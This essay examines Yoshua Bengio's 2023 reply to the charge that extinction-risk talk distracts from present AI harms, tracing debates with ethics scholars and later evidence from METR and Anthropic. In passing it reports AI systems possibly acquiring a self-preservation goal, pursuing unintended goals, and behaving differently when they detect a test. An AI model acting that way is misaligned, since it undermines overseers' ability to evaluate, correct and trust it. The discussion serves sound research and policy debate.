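# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 answer to the charge that catastrophic AI risk distracts from present harms

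## The post and the objection it answers

On 24 June 2023 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long post on his website that answers sceptical questions about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do harm on an enormous scale. Question 16 is about priorities. AI systems already do damage, as when police arrest the wrong person after a faulty face match or medical software treats some groups of patients worse than others. Some of the people who document such cases objected that talk of human extinction was drawing attention away from present harms. Bengio answered that the two concerns are compatible and largely call for the same remedies.

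The dispute is roughly between two communities. Researchers and advocates in AI ethics work mainly on present harms, justice and accountability. Those in AI safety work mainly on catastrophic risk from more capable systems, and much of their technical work is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or society intend. Catastrophic risk is broader than existential risk, which covers only human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Bengio also counts as catastrophic the death of a large fraction of humanity and severe damage to human rights and democracy. Many people belong to both communities, and Bengio's claim to be one of them matters to his answer.

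### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. Global News reporter Mannie (2023) called him one of the most cited computer scientists in the world. His standing made a warning from him more newsworthy than one from most researchers, which is presumably part of why people in AI ethics minded what he chose to warn about.

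He had also worked on AI ethics, their side of the field. In June 2023 The Hub, a Canadian outlet, introduced him as a driving force behind the Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, an early statement of ethical principles. The Université de Montréal began the drafting in November 2017 and, according to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, held 15 workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. The university launched the finished text in December 2018. It has ten principles, most of them common terms in AI ethics: well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, caution, responsibility and sustainable development. Bengio later led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, from 2020 to 2022.

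Bengio began to worry about existential risk later, as he recounts in his August 2023 post *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that humans could lose control of superhuman machines. Bengio understood the argument but did not take it to heart. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away. He thought the field was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

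When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was visibly better at reasoning. It unsettled him that OpenAI had probably changed little in the basic design beyond using more computing power and longer or better training. He had spent over two years working on a way to give these systems what he thought they still lacked, the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call "system 2". If scale alone had achieved so much, and researchers like him were already working on the missing reasoning, the old estimate no longer held.

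In the FAQ, Bengio says that his estimate of the time until superhuman AI, meaning a system that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, had fallen from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He calls the new range a 95% confidence interval there but gives it 90% confidence in the August post, so it is best read as a rough personal judgement. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he presented to a US Senate subcommittee that July, he wrote that Hinton and LeCun had changed their estimates too.

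### March to June 2023

Bengio's first public step was to sign *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* dates his signature to 29 March. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio explained his decision in April in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, where he said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

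In that April post, Bengio sounds closer to his later critics than readers of the FAQ might expect. He distanced himself from much of what others had written in the name of longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. He wrote that long-term risks matter but grow more uncertain with distance, and that "the damage caused to human beings who are alive today" is much more tangible. Asked whether fears about AI were science fiction, he pointed first to discrimination, bias and armed drones. He stressed the danger of what people with bad intentions, or people unaware of the consequences, might do with these tools.

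By 22 May, Bengio's emphasis had shifted to how an autonomous system could come to act against humanity. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* he set out hypotheses and claims about how this could happen, through a malicious builder or badly specified goals. He acknowledged in the opening paragraph that some people saw such risks as a distraction from harms that are "already occurring or are on the horizon". He therefore knew of the objection at least a month before he answered it at length.

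Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, released the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and did not mention present harms. Bengio, Hinton and hundreds of others signed it, including the heads of leading AI companies.

On 22 June Bengio argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a Munk Debate in Toronto, part of a Canadian series of public debates. His partner was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed them. Karl von Wendt, who admits to a strong bias towards Bengio's side, summarised the arguments in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023).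 By his account, Mitchell's case included the distraction objection, that taking existential risk seriously draws attention from the real, short-term risks. Support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%, but the shift may well be noise, because the voting system failed at the end and the organisers collected the final votes by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records the debate as a win for LeCun and Mitchell.

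The FAQ appeared two days after that.

### How the FAQ is built

Bengio wrote the FAQ as a dialogue in which a sceptic who sees no need to worry about superhuman AI asks 22 questions and a worried researcher replies. He added a twenty-third question after posting. He says he wrote it partly for himself, because he would like someone to convince him that the worry is needless. In the first fifteen questions, the sceptic asks whether the danger is real, including whether such machines could exist soon, whether anyone would misuse them, and whether we could just unplug them. The sceptic does not ask what effects the worrying itself might have until Question 16, under the heading "Many AI Risks".

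Before the dialogue stands a poll. Bengio asks readers with relevant expertise to put a probability on four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within 10 years we will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
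- D: if A happens, and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

He combines the answers as P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming the two are independent once A is true. A reader who gave A 50%, B and C 20% each, and D 80% would get 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.2, or about 3.6%. The formula is meant to replace one unmanageable question with four narrower ones. It has no bearing on Question 16, because a reader could arrive at 3.6% or 30% and still think that public talk about the number does harm.

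In the preamble, Bengio says he is "not an ethics expert" and names harms that AI was already causing or contributing to: the amplification of discrimination, and the concentration of expertise, money and power in a small, unrepresentative group. He refers readers to Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* and Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, two standard books on how automated systems treat Black and poor people. He also says that some of his answers will dispute the supposed opposition between present harms and catastrophic risk.

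Bengio thanks 22 people for comments on the draft, most of them from machine learning and AI safety. They include Stuart Russell and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as well as Sasha Luccioni, a sharp critic of the industry who studies the environmental and social harms of AI.

### What Question 16 claims

In Question 16, the sceptic objects that stressing existential risk will probably "remove attention from the current harms of AI" and from the "marginalized voices" that describe continuing injustices tied to AI and other technologies.

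The objection is a prediction about the effects of emphasizing existential risk, and it could be correct even if that risk is large and real. Mitchell believed both that the risk was negligible and that discussing it did damage. The two beliefs often appear together in debate, but a person could accept all of Bengio's argument about rogue AI and still believe that discussing the risk does damage.

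In 2023, the wider distraction objection combined at least four claims. The first is that public attention is limited, so headlines about extinction crowd out headlines about wrongful arrests. The second is that grants, regulators' staff and parliamentary time are also limited and may follow the headlines. The third is that famous scientists with speculative worries displace the people, many of them women and many of them Black, who had documented actual injuries for years. Finally, some critics suspect that AI companies gain from the change of subject, since warnings that a product might end the world make it sound powerful. Mannie reported the charge that such warnings give tech giants "free publicity", and Mitchell told The Hub before the debate that it is "great marketing" to call your system powerful enough to destroy humanity.

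In Question 16, the sceptic makes the claims about attention and voices but does not mention budgets or legislation, although Bengio's answer relies a good deal on legislation. The sceptic raises the suspicion about companies separately, in Question 22, asking whether the whole discussion is hype that serves "a clique of AI experts and a small group of companies".

The claims about attention and voices are worth separating because one can be true while the other is false. Suppose the extinction warnings made politicians more interested in AI of every kind, and bias and surveillance got more coverage than before. The claim about attention would then be false, but the claim about voices could still be true if reporters and ministers now asked Bengio and Hinton for comment instead of the people who had worked on bias.

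### The exchange on Democracy Now!

Bengio had already faced the objection in person. On 1 June, two days after the Statement on AI Risk, he appeared with Tegmark and Tawana Petty on the American news programme Democracy Now!. Petty was director of policy and advocacy at the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against racism, sexism and other forms of oppression encoded in AI. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*, Bengio gave a version of his later answer before Petty spoke. He told the hosts that governance frameworks would be useful for all the risks of AI, including discrimination, bias and privacy.

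Petty said many women had warned of existing harms for years, and she named Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Alondra Nelson. The harms she listed were discrimination in medicine, police surveillance of protesters, and false arrests after misidentification, with two prominent cases in Detroit. She said it would have been "really great" to have had the voices of these "mostly white men who are in the tech industry" back then, but they had paid no attention and were now talking about futuristic risks.

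One of the hosts, Nermeen Shaikh, turned this into the distraction objection and put it to Tegmark. He said he supported everything Petty had said and denied that anyone had to choose between the two causes. He compared such a choice to stopping work on cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention. He added that visible infighting among people trying to rein in the big technology companies helps the companies' lobbyists, and that once humanity is extinct the other issues "cease to even matter". But if extinction cancels every other concern, it is hard to see the two causes as equals in the way his comparison to cancer and stroke implies.

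Petty agreed that collaboration was needed but disputed who had failed to offer it. She said that "cooperation has not been lacking" among people who work in ethics. She said Google had fired Gebru for warning about large language models before ChatGPT reached the public, and that companies had shut down their ethics departments.

Bengio began his reply with what he called a correction. He said he had worked on the negative social impact of AI for many years, and cited the Montréal Declaration (which he dated to 2016, a year too early) and a department at Mila devoted to human rights. "I think these accusations are just false," he said. He then used Tegmark's comparison, with heart disease in place of stroke, to argue that nobody needs to choose between fighting heart disease and fighting cancer. He added that new regulation would help with all the risks at once in the short term.

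Petty came back to this at the end of the programme. She said she respected the two men's work and had not meant to attack it. But people were already dying from discrimination by health algorithms, she said, police were already misidentifying people, and government services were making applicants pass a face scan to get benefits. She accepted the offer of an alliance and said it should start with these harms, where she saw many opportunities to collaborate "to prevent the existing threats".

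Bengio had already given most of his answer to Question 16 in this text, three weeks before the FAQ. He appealed to the Montréal Declaration, refused to choose between addressing present harms and catastrophic risks, and promised that the same regulation would serve both causes. In the FAQ, he replaced the example of diseases with climate change.

Bengio's reply to Petty is a fair defence of his own record. The declaration is real, he had pushed for years to bring a major AI conference to Africa, and by his own later account he cared about discrimination well before he worried about extinction. But his record does not answer Petty's complaint about the profession, which was that its leading men had not listened to warnings from women outside their circle, and that a company had got rid of one of those women for giving them. He partly addresses this complaint in the preamble to the FAQ, where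 he cites Benjamin, one of the five women Petty had named, and observes that the small group with power over AI consists "more often" of white men from the richest countries. In his answer to Question 16 he asks for "all the voices" to join the discussion. He does not mention Gebru's dismissal or the closed ethics departments there, and he had not addressed them on air either.

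## Bengio's reasons for saying the two concerns are compatible

In Answer 16, Bengio gives several independent reasons. He says that nobody has to choose between present harms and catastrophic risk, that much of the same regulation and testing would reduce both, and that discrimination and concentrated corporate power are themselves part of the alignment problem. He also makes a separate factual claim that media attention to extinction was speeding up regulation in 2023. In Answers 17 and 18, he explains how to weigh a risk that nobody can calculate and why a person who fears extinction should care about democracy.

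### The climate comparison

Bengio first argues that a harm that exists today is no reason to neglect a larger one that may come later. For example, the droughts that climate change is already causing do not justify ignoring future sea-level rise.

But the sceptic in Question 16 was complaining about emphasis and did not propose to ignore anything. Droughts and rising seas also have a common cause in greenhouse gas emissions, so a country that cuts emissions works against both, whereas AI's harms may have no such common cause. Where the remedies differ, they compete, since a government cannot spend the same money on a sea wall and on irrigation. The comparison therefore applies to AI only as far as present harms and catastrophic risk also share a remedy, which is Bengio's next claim. On its own, it shows that a person can consistently care about both.

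In July 2023, weeks after the FAQ, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued that attention is scarce. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of Mila, the institute Bengio founded, wrote it with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, that academics cannot study every risk at once, and that public attention concentrates on the same issues because people take cues from one another. They objected mainly to the phrase "global priority" in the Statement on AI Risk. They took this to mean one of society's highest priorities, which they said "necessarily implies" moving attention and money away from privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They gave asteroid strikes as an example of a real existential risk on which we spend little because climate change is more pressing.

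Richards and colleagues also claimed that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known risks, but that giving priority to known risks does not impair work on existential risk. Finite attention alone does not support this, because a parliament that spends its session on hiring software has less time for everything else, including existential risk. The claim also depends on their beliefs that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely and that dealing with today's problems would prevent much of the danger anyway. In their view, any route to extinction has to pass "checkpoints" where people would notice and could step in, such as the full automation of mining, shipping and chip-making, or AI control of weapons of mass destruction. So they disagree with Bengio largely about how likely the catastrophe is and how much warning we would get, and only partly about attention.

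That September, an interviewer sympathetic to AI safety asked the three Mila researchers how their view differed from telling people to forget about cutting emissions and concentrate on the damage climate change does now. They answered that scientists understand emissions far better, and that the current level is virtually guaranteed to do substantial harm. Sridhar added that everyone knows the remedy is to emit less, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether even a pause in development would make anyone safer.

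Richards likened AI in 2023 to climate science in the 1970s, when the data were not yet clear. He granted that limiting emissions earlier would have made the present transition easier, but thought that limiting industry too early would have prevented much of the benefit of industrialisation. He said he would make AI safety a priority if the situation came to resemble climate science around the year 2000.

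### Richards's condition in late 2026

Some of the evidence Richards was waiting for is now available. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks and checks which ones a model can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report fast gains by public models in the abilities needed for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task the best models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some abilities are still growing exponentially in the update, which adds much longer tasks. The models' judgement still lags behind these abilities. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were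 worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's work inside the AI company Anthropic bears more directly on catastrophe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the company's progress at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), notes that the range is wide, roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. The danger signs in the Noema essay's checkpoints were robots, supply chains and weapons, not faster AI research. However, this acceleration is close to the route Bengio described in July 2024 in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he wrote that an AI need only match the best humans at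 AI research, because one company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies at once.

All this probably does not amount to climate science in 2000. By then, climate scientists could check one another's public records of temperature and carbon dioxide. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The catastrophe is also still a forecast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Researchers still do not agree on a remedy. The comparison with the 1970s no longer fits what AI can do, but it still fits fairly well on how large the danger is and what would reduce it.

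### Uncertain risks and democratic government

Bengio himself replies to the problem of poor data in Answer 17. The sceptic there says that we should heavily discount risks that are distant or hard to model, and so basically ignore extinction. Bengio accepts the discounting and gives it as one reason he cares so much about present harms. But he says that the size of a harm also counts, and that many experts put the chance of an enormous one well above negligible.

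He then distinguishes "unlikely" from "uncertain". Getting twenty heads in a row from a fair coin is unlikely, with a known probability of about one in a million. Whether somebody will lose control of an AI system in the next twenty years is uncertain, because the probability might be small or large and nobody knows how to calculate it. Bengio says that if a scenario is broadly plausible and only the details are unclear, the sensible response is to study it.

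Richards and colleagues largely meet this modest demand, since they want some research on existential risk to continue. They reject a version of Pascal's wager in which an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero outweighs everything else. Bengio's argument does not depend on infinite harm. In 2024 he cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction-level harm, far above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's wager suspect. He added that such polls are not enough on their own to drive policy.

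Answer 17 is in tension with Answer 16, though. Multiplying size by probability ranks risks, and a 5% chance of extinction would outrank almost any harm AI does now. Someone who reasons this way and has a fixed budget will end up choosing between the two causes. The two answers are compatible only if the resources for both causes can grow, or if the same work helps with both.

In Answer 18, Bengio argues that protecting democracy and human rights is necessary to reduce existential risk. He is replying to a sceptic who fears that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify total surveillance, with a camera around every neck. Bengio says authoritarian governments care first about their own power and have few checks on their mistakes, and their leaders may wrongly believe that an AI disaster would spare them. By this reasoning, disinformation that weakens democracy today also makes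 a later catastrophe more likely.

This link is stronger than the sea-level comparison because here a present harm helps cause the future one, but it does not cover everything on Tawana Petty's list. A wrongful arrest in Detroit matters whether or not it makes rogue AI more likely, and valuing democracy as protection against extinction gives no reason to care about that arrest. One of Bengio's proposed safeguards would also limit the rights he wants to protect. Besides labels on machine-made content and a ban on counterfeiting human identities, he wants people to register in person for any internet account that lets them act online, which would make it harder for dissidents, as well as bots, to stay anonymous.

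### One law for a hiring tool and a frontier model

In Answer 16, Bengio says the "technical and political infrastructure" that would reduce unfairness now overlaps greatly with what would reduce the risk of catastrophe later. He lists regulation, oversight, audits and tests of potential harm. In Answer 3, he adds licensing and reporting requirements, and calls such policies generic because they apply to all technologies.

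A law could require developers to test a system before release, let outsiders audit it, and report incidents afterwards. The same law could apply to a hiring tool that ranks job applicants and to a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems).

Testers of the hiring tool can take real applications, change the name or the sex, and see whether the scores change. If the tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women with the same qualifications, the results already show the harm. Testers of a frontier model cannot stage a catastrophe, so they look for the ability to do damage, such as breaking into computer systems, and for signs that the model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

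The two kinds of harm also call for testing at different times. A hiring tool harms no applicant until an employer uses it, so testing it before release is early enough. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely in outside use than in use inside the company. If so, a test just before release would come after the riskier period had begun.

Auditors of the hiring tool need the applicants' data, the employer's decisions and some knowledge of discrimination law. Auditors of the frontier model need unreleased models, training records and staff who can interpret them. Both need a legal right of access, because otherwise the company sets the terms of the audit. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only Anthropic's own report to work from, and Anthropic had the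 right to veto the review or redact any part of it, though it did neither.

Incident reports work better for the hiring tool than for a frontier model. Each case does limited harm and the same fault recurs, so a regulator can learn from a hundred complaints and order a fix, as long as applicants find out that software rejected them. Reports of near misses with a frontier model would also be useful, but a report of a catastrophe would come too late to help.

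Legal duties to disclose, rights of access, penalties, and a regulator with technical staff can serve both concerns, but each concern needs mostly its own tests and its own specialists to run them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the empirical standards of the two fields "almost entirely disjoint". Safety researchers attack models to provoke dangerous failures, while ethics researchers audit systems in their social setting to find bias.

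Bengio is roughly right about the political infrastructure, but only if the law covers both systems. A statute that applied only above some threshold of computing power would not cover the hiring tool. Critics suspect that some companies would like such a law. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) say that one way companies benefit from talk about existential risk is that they can appear to call for regulation while avoiding rules on "lesser" technologies.

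### Open release

The two aims conflict on one policy, open release, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can run, study or alter the model. Richards and colleagues accept that limits on open release make sense for someone who wants to stop an autonomous AI from escaping human control. But such limits may handicap efforts to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies. Bengio himself says concentrated power is one of the harms AI already contributes to.

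In Answers 19 and 20, Bengio quotes Hinton's question about how people would feel about open-source development of nuclear weapons. He argues that everyone can share in the profits of AI, and in decisions about it, without owning it. He would leave most AI alone, since specialised systems are much safer. For large general systems that somebody could turn into weapons, he would consider keeping the code and parameters secret. Ideally, neutral international organisations would hold them, something like a combination of the International Atomic Energy Agency and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Governments could still inspect a system whose code was not public.

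This prevents a monopoly only if the international organisation exists. Until it does, closing the models leaves them with a handful of companies, and in Answer 22 Bengio warns against magnifying their power. In July 2024 he was more relaxed about current systems, writing that open release might plausibly do more good than harm to safety for the time being, because academics need models to study, and that elected governments should decide when this changes. For closed models, he suggested giving trustworthy researchers controlled access and including members of civil society on company boards. These measures would help an approved auditor much more than a critic whom neither the company nor the regulator trusts, and Petty's complaint was that the industry had not listened to its critics.

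In their interview, the three Mila researchers suggested policies that both communities could call for: audits of AI systems, a requirement that systems be interpretable, so that people can work out why a system produces a given result, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Bengio's answer already includes audits, and he had favoured such a ban before he worried about extinction. So people who reject his view of the danger accept a good part of his programme, though their list does not include limits on open release.

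### Bias as misalignment

Bengio's remaining reason concerns the concept of misalignment. In Answer 9 he says that misalignment already exists wherever systems behave in ways we do not want, and he gives bias and discrimination as examples. In Answer 16 he extends the idea to companies whose goals and incentives do not match society's needs.

This explains some cases. Suppose an employer wants the best candidates and trains a tool on past hiring decisions. The tool learns to find people who resemble earlier hires, so if managers preferred men, it will too. The employer gave the tool a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and the tool optimised the stand-in. Safety researchers fear the same mistake with far more capable systems.

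Other cases do not fit, such as a police force buying a face-recognition system to track protesters. If the system works perfectly, it is well aligned with the police, but the protesters are worse off than they would be with a faulty one. Better training methods will not settle who gets to decide what the system is for.

Bristow and colleagues object to the word "misalignment", which they find euphemistic for an automated decision that damages somebody's job prospects, credit score or criminal record. The term also suggests two well-defined things that an engineer could bring into line, but people disagree about whose preferences count, and disadvantaged people may have learned to expect too little.

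The charge that Bengio turns politics into engineering is not quite fair, because he includes corporations and their incentives in alignment, and in Answer 9 he presents democracy as the way the many balance the powerful few. But alignment in this broad sense covers nearly every conflict between private interest and public good, and the technical field of alignment has no special tools for most of them. In July 2024 Bengio instead separated the problem of alignment and control from a "coordination problem", which he also called the politics of AI and which includes preventing any person, company or government from abusing the technology. This division is clearer, and it moves concentrated power out of alignment, where Bengio had put it in Answer 16.

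If bias and loss of control were one problem in practice, the same people would probably study both. Some in AI safety hoped for this early on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes many principles of existential safety as having present-day analogues in safety and ethics that could lead to collaboration. To see how much collaboration happened, Roytburg and Miller selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and 9.5% used both. About 83% of co-authorship links were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

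In the same study, however, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. Neither this figure nor the earlier one deserves much weight alone, because keywords are a crude measure and one word from each list is enough to label a paper "mixed". Roytburg and Miller also stress that 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the camps, but shuffling the labels at random gives about 53%, so most of that concentration is unrelated to the divide. Most likely, many researchers write about both subjects over a career but rarely combine them in one paper.

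Much safety research also has nothing to do with extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed work, covers a large body of research on immediate problems with current systems, including how to make them robust against attack and interpret them. This supports Bengio's view that work on the two concerns overlaps. The review also warns, in a point that applies to how Bengio presents this work, that tying safety closely to existential risk may keep out researchers with other motives and create resistance among people who doubt the extreme predictions.

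### The restatement of July 2024

A year after the FAQ, Bengio returned to the objection because people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe. In his words, they said the subject would "suck all the air out of the room". Bengio replied that democracies hold many discussions at once, and that it would be unusual to tell someone to stop talking about climate change because it might harm discussion of child labour. He also returned to his climate comparison, this time using long-term mitigation and short-term adaptation as the two sides.

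Bengio uses the child-labour example differently from the sea-level one. Climate change and child labour have no common remedy, so instead of relying on overlap, he defends the right to raise a second serious subject. That defence is sound, but it does not answer his Mila colleagues, who objected to making extinction risk a global priority, not to discussing or researching it. Climate mitigation and adaptation also often compete for the same budget.

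Bengio conceded that he would understand his critics' worry about adding noise to public debate if they had a strong argument that catastrophic AI risk was impossible. But he wrote that there are plausible ways for a superhuman AI to acquire a goal of self-preservation, the simplest being that a human gives it one. He argued that the stakes would justify attention even at a low probability, and that the danger might be only a few years away, while laws and treaties take longer. His condition is a very high bar for his critics to meet, since Richards and colleagues had said outright that extinction by AI is "not an impossibility". Bengio also seems to concede more than he notices. If talk of an impossible danger would do harm by crowding out other subjects, talk of an improbable one may do some of the same harm, which one would then have to weigh against the chance that the warning is right.

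Bengio closed by arguing that everyone who wants strong regulation should unite. He wrote that both groups want governments to protect the public through regulation and oversight, that recent bills tend to cover both kinds of risk, and that the technology lobby has weakened or deflected legislation in many countries while its opponents fight each other. Richards had already said in the 2023 interview that he would have supported the Statement on AI Risk if it had called extinction something that researchers need to consider.

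## How ethics scholars and safety researchers responded

Hardly anyone published a reply to Question 16 itself. Most critics in 2023 were answering Geoffrey Hinton, the pause letter or the Statement on AI Risk, and several wrote before the FAQ appeared. A few addressed Bengio's public stand. The critics' arguments are relevant to his answer because he was replying to people like them, but they are not assessments of it.

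### A panel in Montreal

The closest thing to a direct reply came out of a meeting that Bengio initiated. On 14 August 2023, seven weeks after he posted the FAQ, he met at Mila with scholars of law, philosophy, communication and political science to discuss the dangers of AI. *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024), from Obvia, a Quebec research network on the social effects of AI, collects written answers by most of these scholars.

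Caroline Lequesne, a legal scholar at Université Côte d'Azur, accepted that the darkest scenarios were possible, even probable, and that governments should prepare for them. But she thought recent debate had already done damage by encouraging "the sacrifice of the present in the name of a hypothetical future". If governments neglected deepfake pornography and the manipulation of public opinion, she argued, they would be ignoring the vulnerable people whom these systems hurt first and telling companies that they could carry on. She proposed an accountability system that covers all the risks, with graduated responses, and thought the European Union's approach promising. Her proposal is close to Bengio's programme even though she made the distraction objection, which counts in favour of his claim that the remedies overlap.

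Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher at McGill University, saw no sign that an uncontrollable superintelligence was imminent or even likely, but still wanted binding regulation. He thought it crucial for people who worry about AI to know that they can hold both views. If campaigners base their case for regulation on the risk of extinction, people who find that risk far-fetched may see no reason to regulate AI.

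Sonja Solomun, who studies communication at McGill, disagreed most with Bengio. She argued that minimising harm is not enough, because reducing a tool's harms never makes it neutral. She said regulators should also ask whether a use is justified at all, and should ban some uses, such as requiring people to accept surveillance to get housing or education. Audits and tests, which make up much of Bengio's shared infrastructure, usually come after someone has decided the system should exist. Bengio applied a similar test to the most powerful systems, which he wanted governments to ban unless they were convincingly safe. Solomun also recommended the work of Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Timnit Gebru, three of the five women Tawana Petty had named on Democracy Now!

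According to Obvia, everyone recognised the need for international governance. They disagreed about how plausible loss of control was and how much priority it deserved, apparently in part because they had different ideas of what intelligence is. Bengio's Mila colleagues had disagreed with him on much the same point.

### Urgency

Some critics of the wider campaign objected mainly to its focus on the future. On 15 May, the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) answered Hinton and the pause letter in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*. They wrote that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to the people and the planet that AI affects today. They counted environmental damage among the present harms, putting the emissions of computing above those of aviation and citing an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of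 water a day for cooling.

Bengio does not mention AI's energy and water use in Answer 16, though doing so would have helped his case. The limit on ever larger training runs that the pause letter asked for would slow the growth of both the environmental damage and the capabilities he fears. Few other measures would serve both causes without requiring separate tests and specialists.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the Statement on AI Risk, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, as the pandemic and the threat of nuclear war then were. If the Statement's signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, it continued, the industry leaders among them should shut their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If they did not, the risk of extinction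 was less urgent than the Statement implied.

The dilemma is more awkward for a company chief who signs and then keeps building than for Bengio, who called for a halt to larger models. He also pointed out that laws and treaties take years, which makes preparation urgent, but critics could accept this without giving the risk of extinction the same priority as a war already under way.

### Who gets listened to

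A month before Petty complained that the field's leading men had ignored early warnings from women, Margaret Mitchell made a similar complaint about Hinton. O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, reported on 3 May that Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team (not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate), was upset with him. She said Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position at Google, even after the company ousted Gebru in 2020. Mitchell lost her own job there in the aftermath. She called it "a privilege" that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography to worry about something further off.

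Her criticism does not fully apply to Bengio. As O'Brien noted, he was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who had not taken a job with a technology giant, and he had talked for years about biased data, automated weapons and disruption to the job market. On the day of Mitchell's remarks, he said his main concern was that people would use chatbots to destabilise democracies, spread disinformation and mount cyberattacks.

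Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University whom Bengio once supervised, raised an objection that applies to Bengio and that Bengio's record does not answer. In an interview with VentureBeat soon after the Statement on AI Risk, Cho said he had immense respect for Bengio and Hinton, and that they were entitled to their own estimates of what might happen. But he was troubled by a story about "hero scientists". Thousands of people had built machine learning over decades, yet the open letters always put the same two names at the top, and the public took their forecasts as more than personal judgements. Cho would not offer his own forecast because, he said, his authority was "not well-calibrated".

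Bengio's appeals to expertise are open to this criticism, but he does not just ask readers to trust him. The poll at the start of the FAQ lets them enter their own probabilities, and he proposes averaging the answers of many experts. However, newspapers were more likely to report his fear than his method for checking it.

Cho also complained about what the talk of extinction had displaced, though his complaint differed from that of most people in AI ethics. He had read the transcript of a recent US Senate hearing on AI and found no concrete proposal for addressing its immediate harms or gaining its immediate benefits. When a senator raised the military use of AI, which was already happening, Sam Altman of OpenAI had no proposal for regulating it. Cho wanted more attention on fairer healthcare and small, tangible successes, and he spent half his time designing antibodies and drugs at the biotechnology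 company Genentech. He said existential risk was "sucking the air out of the room". A year later, Bengio reported hearing the same complaint in nearly the same words.

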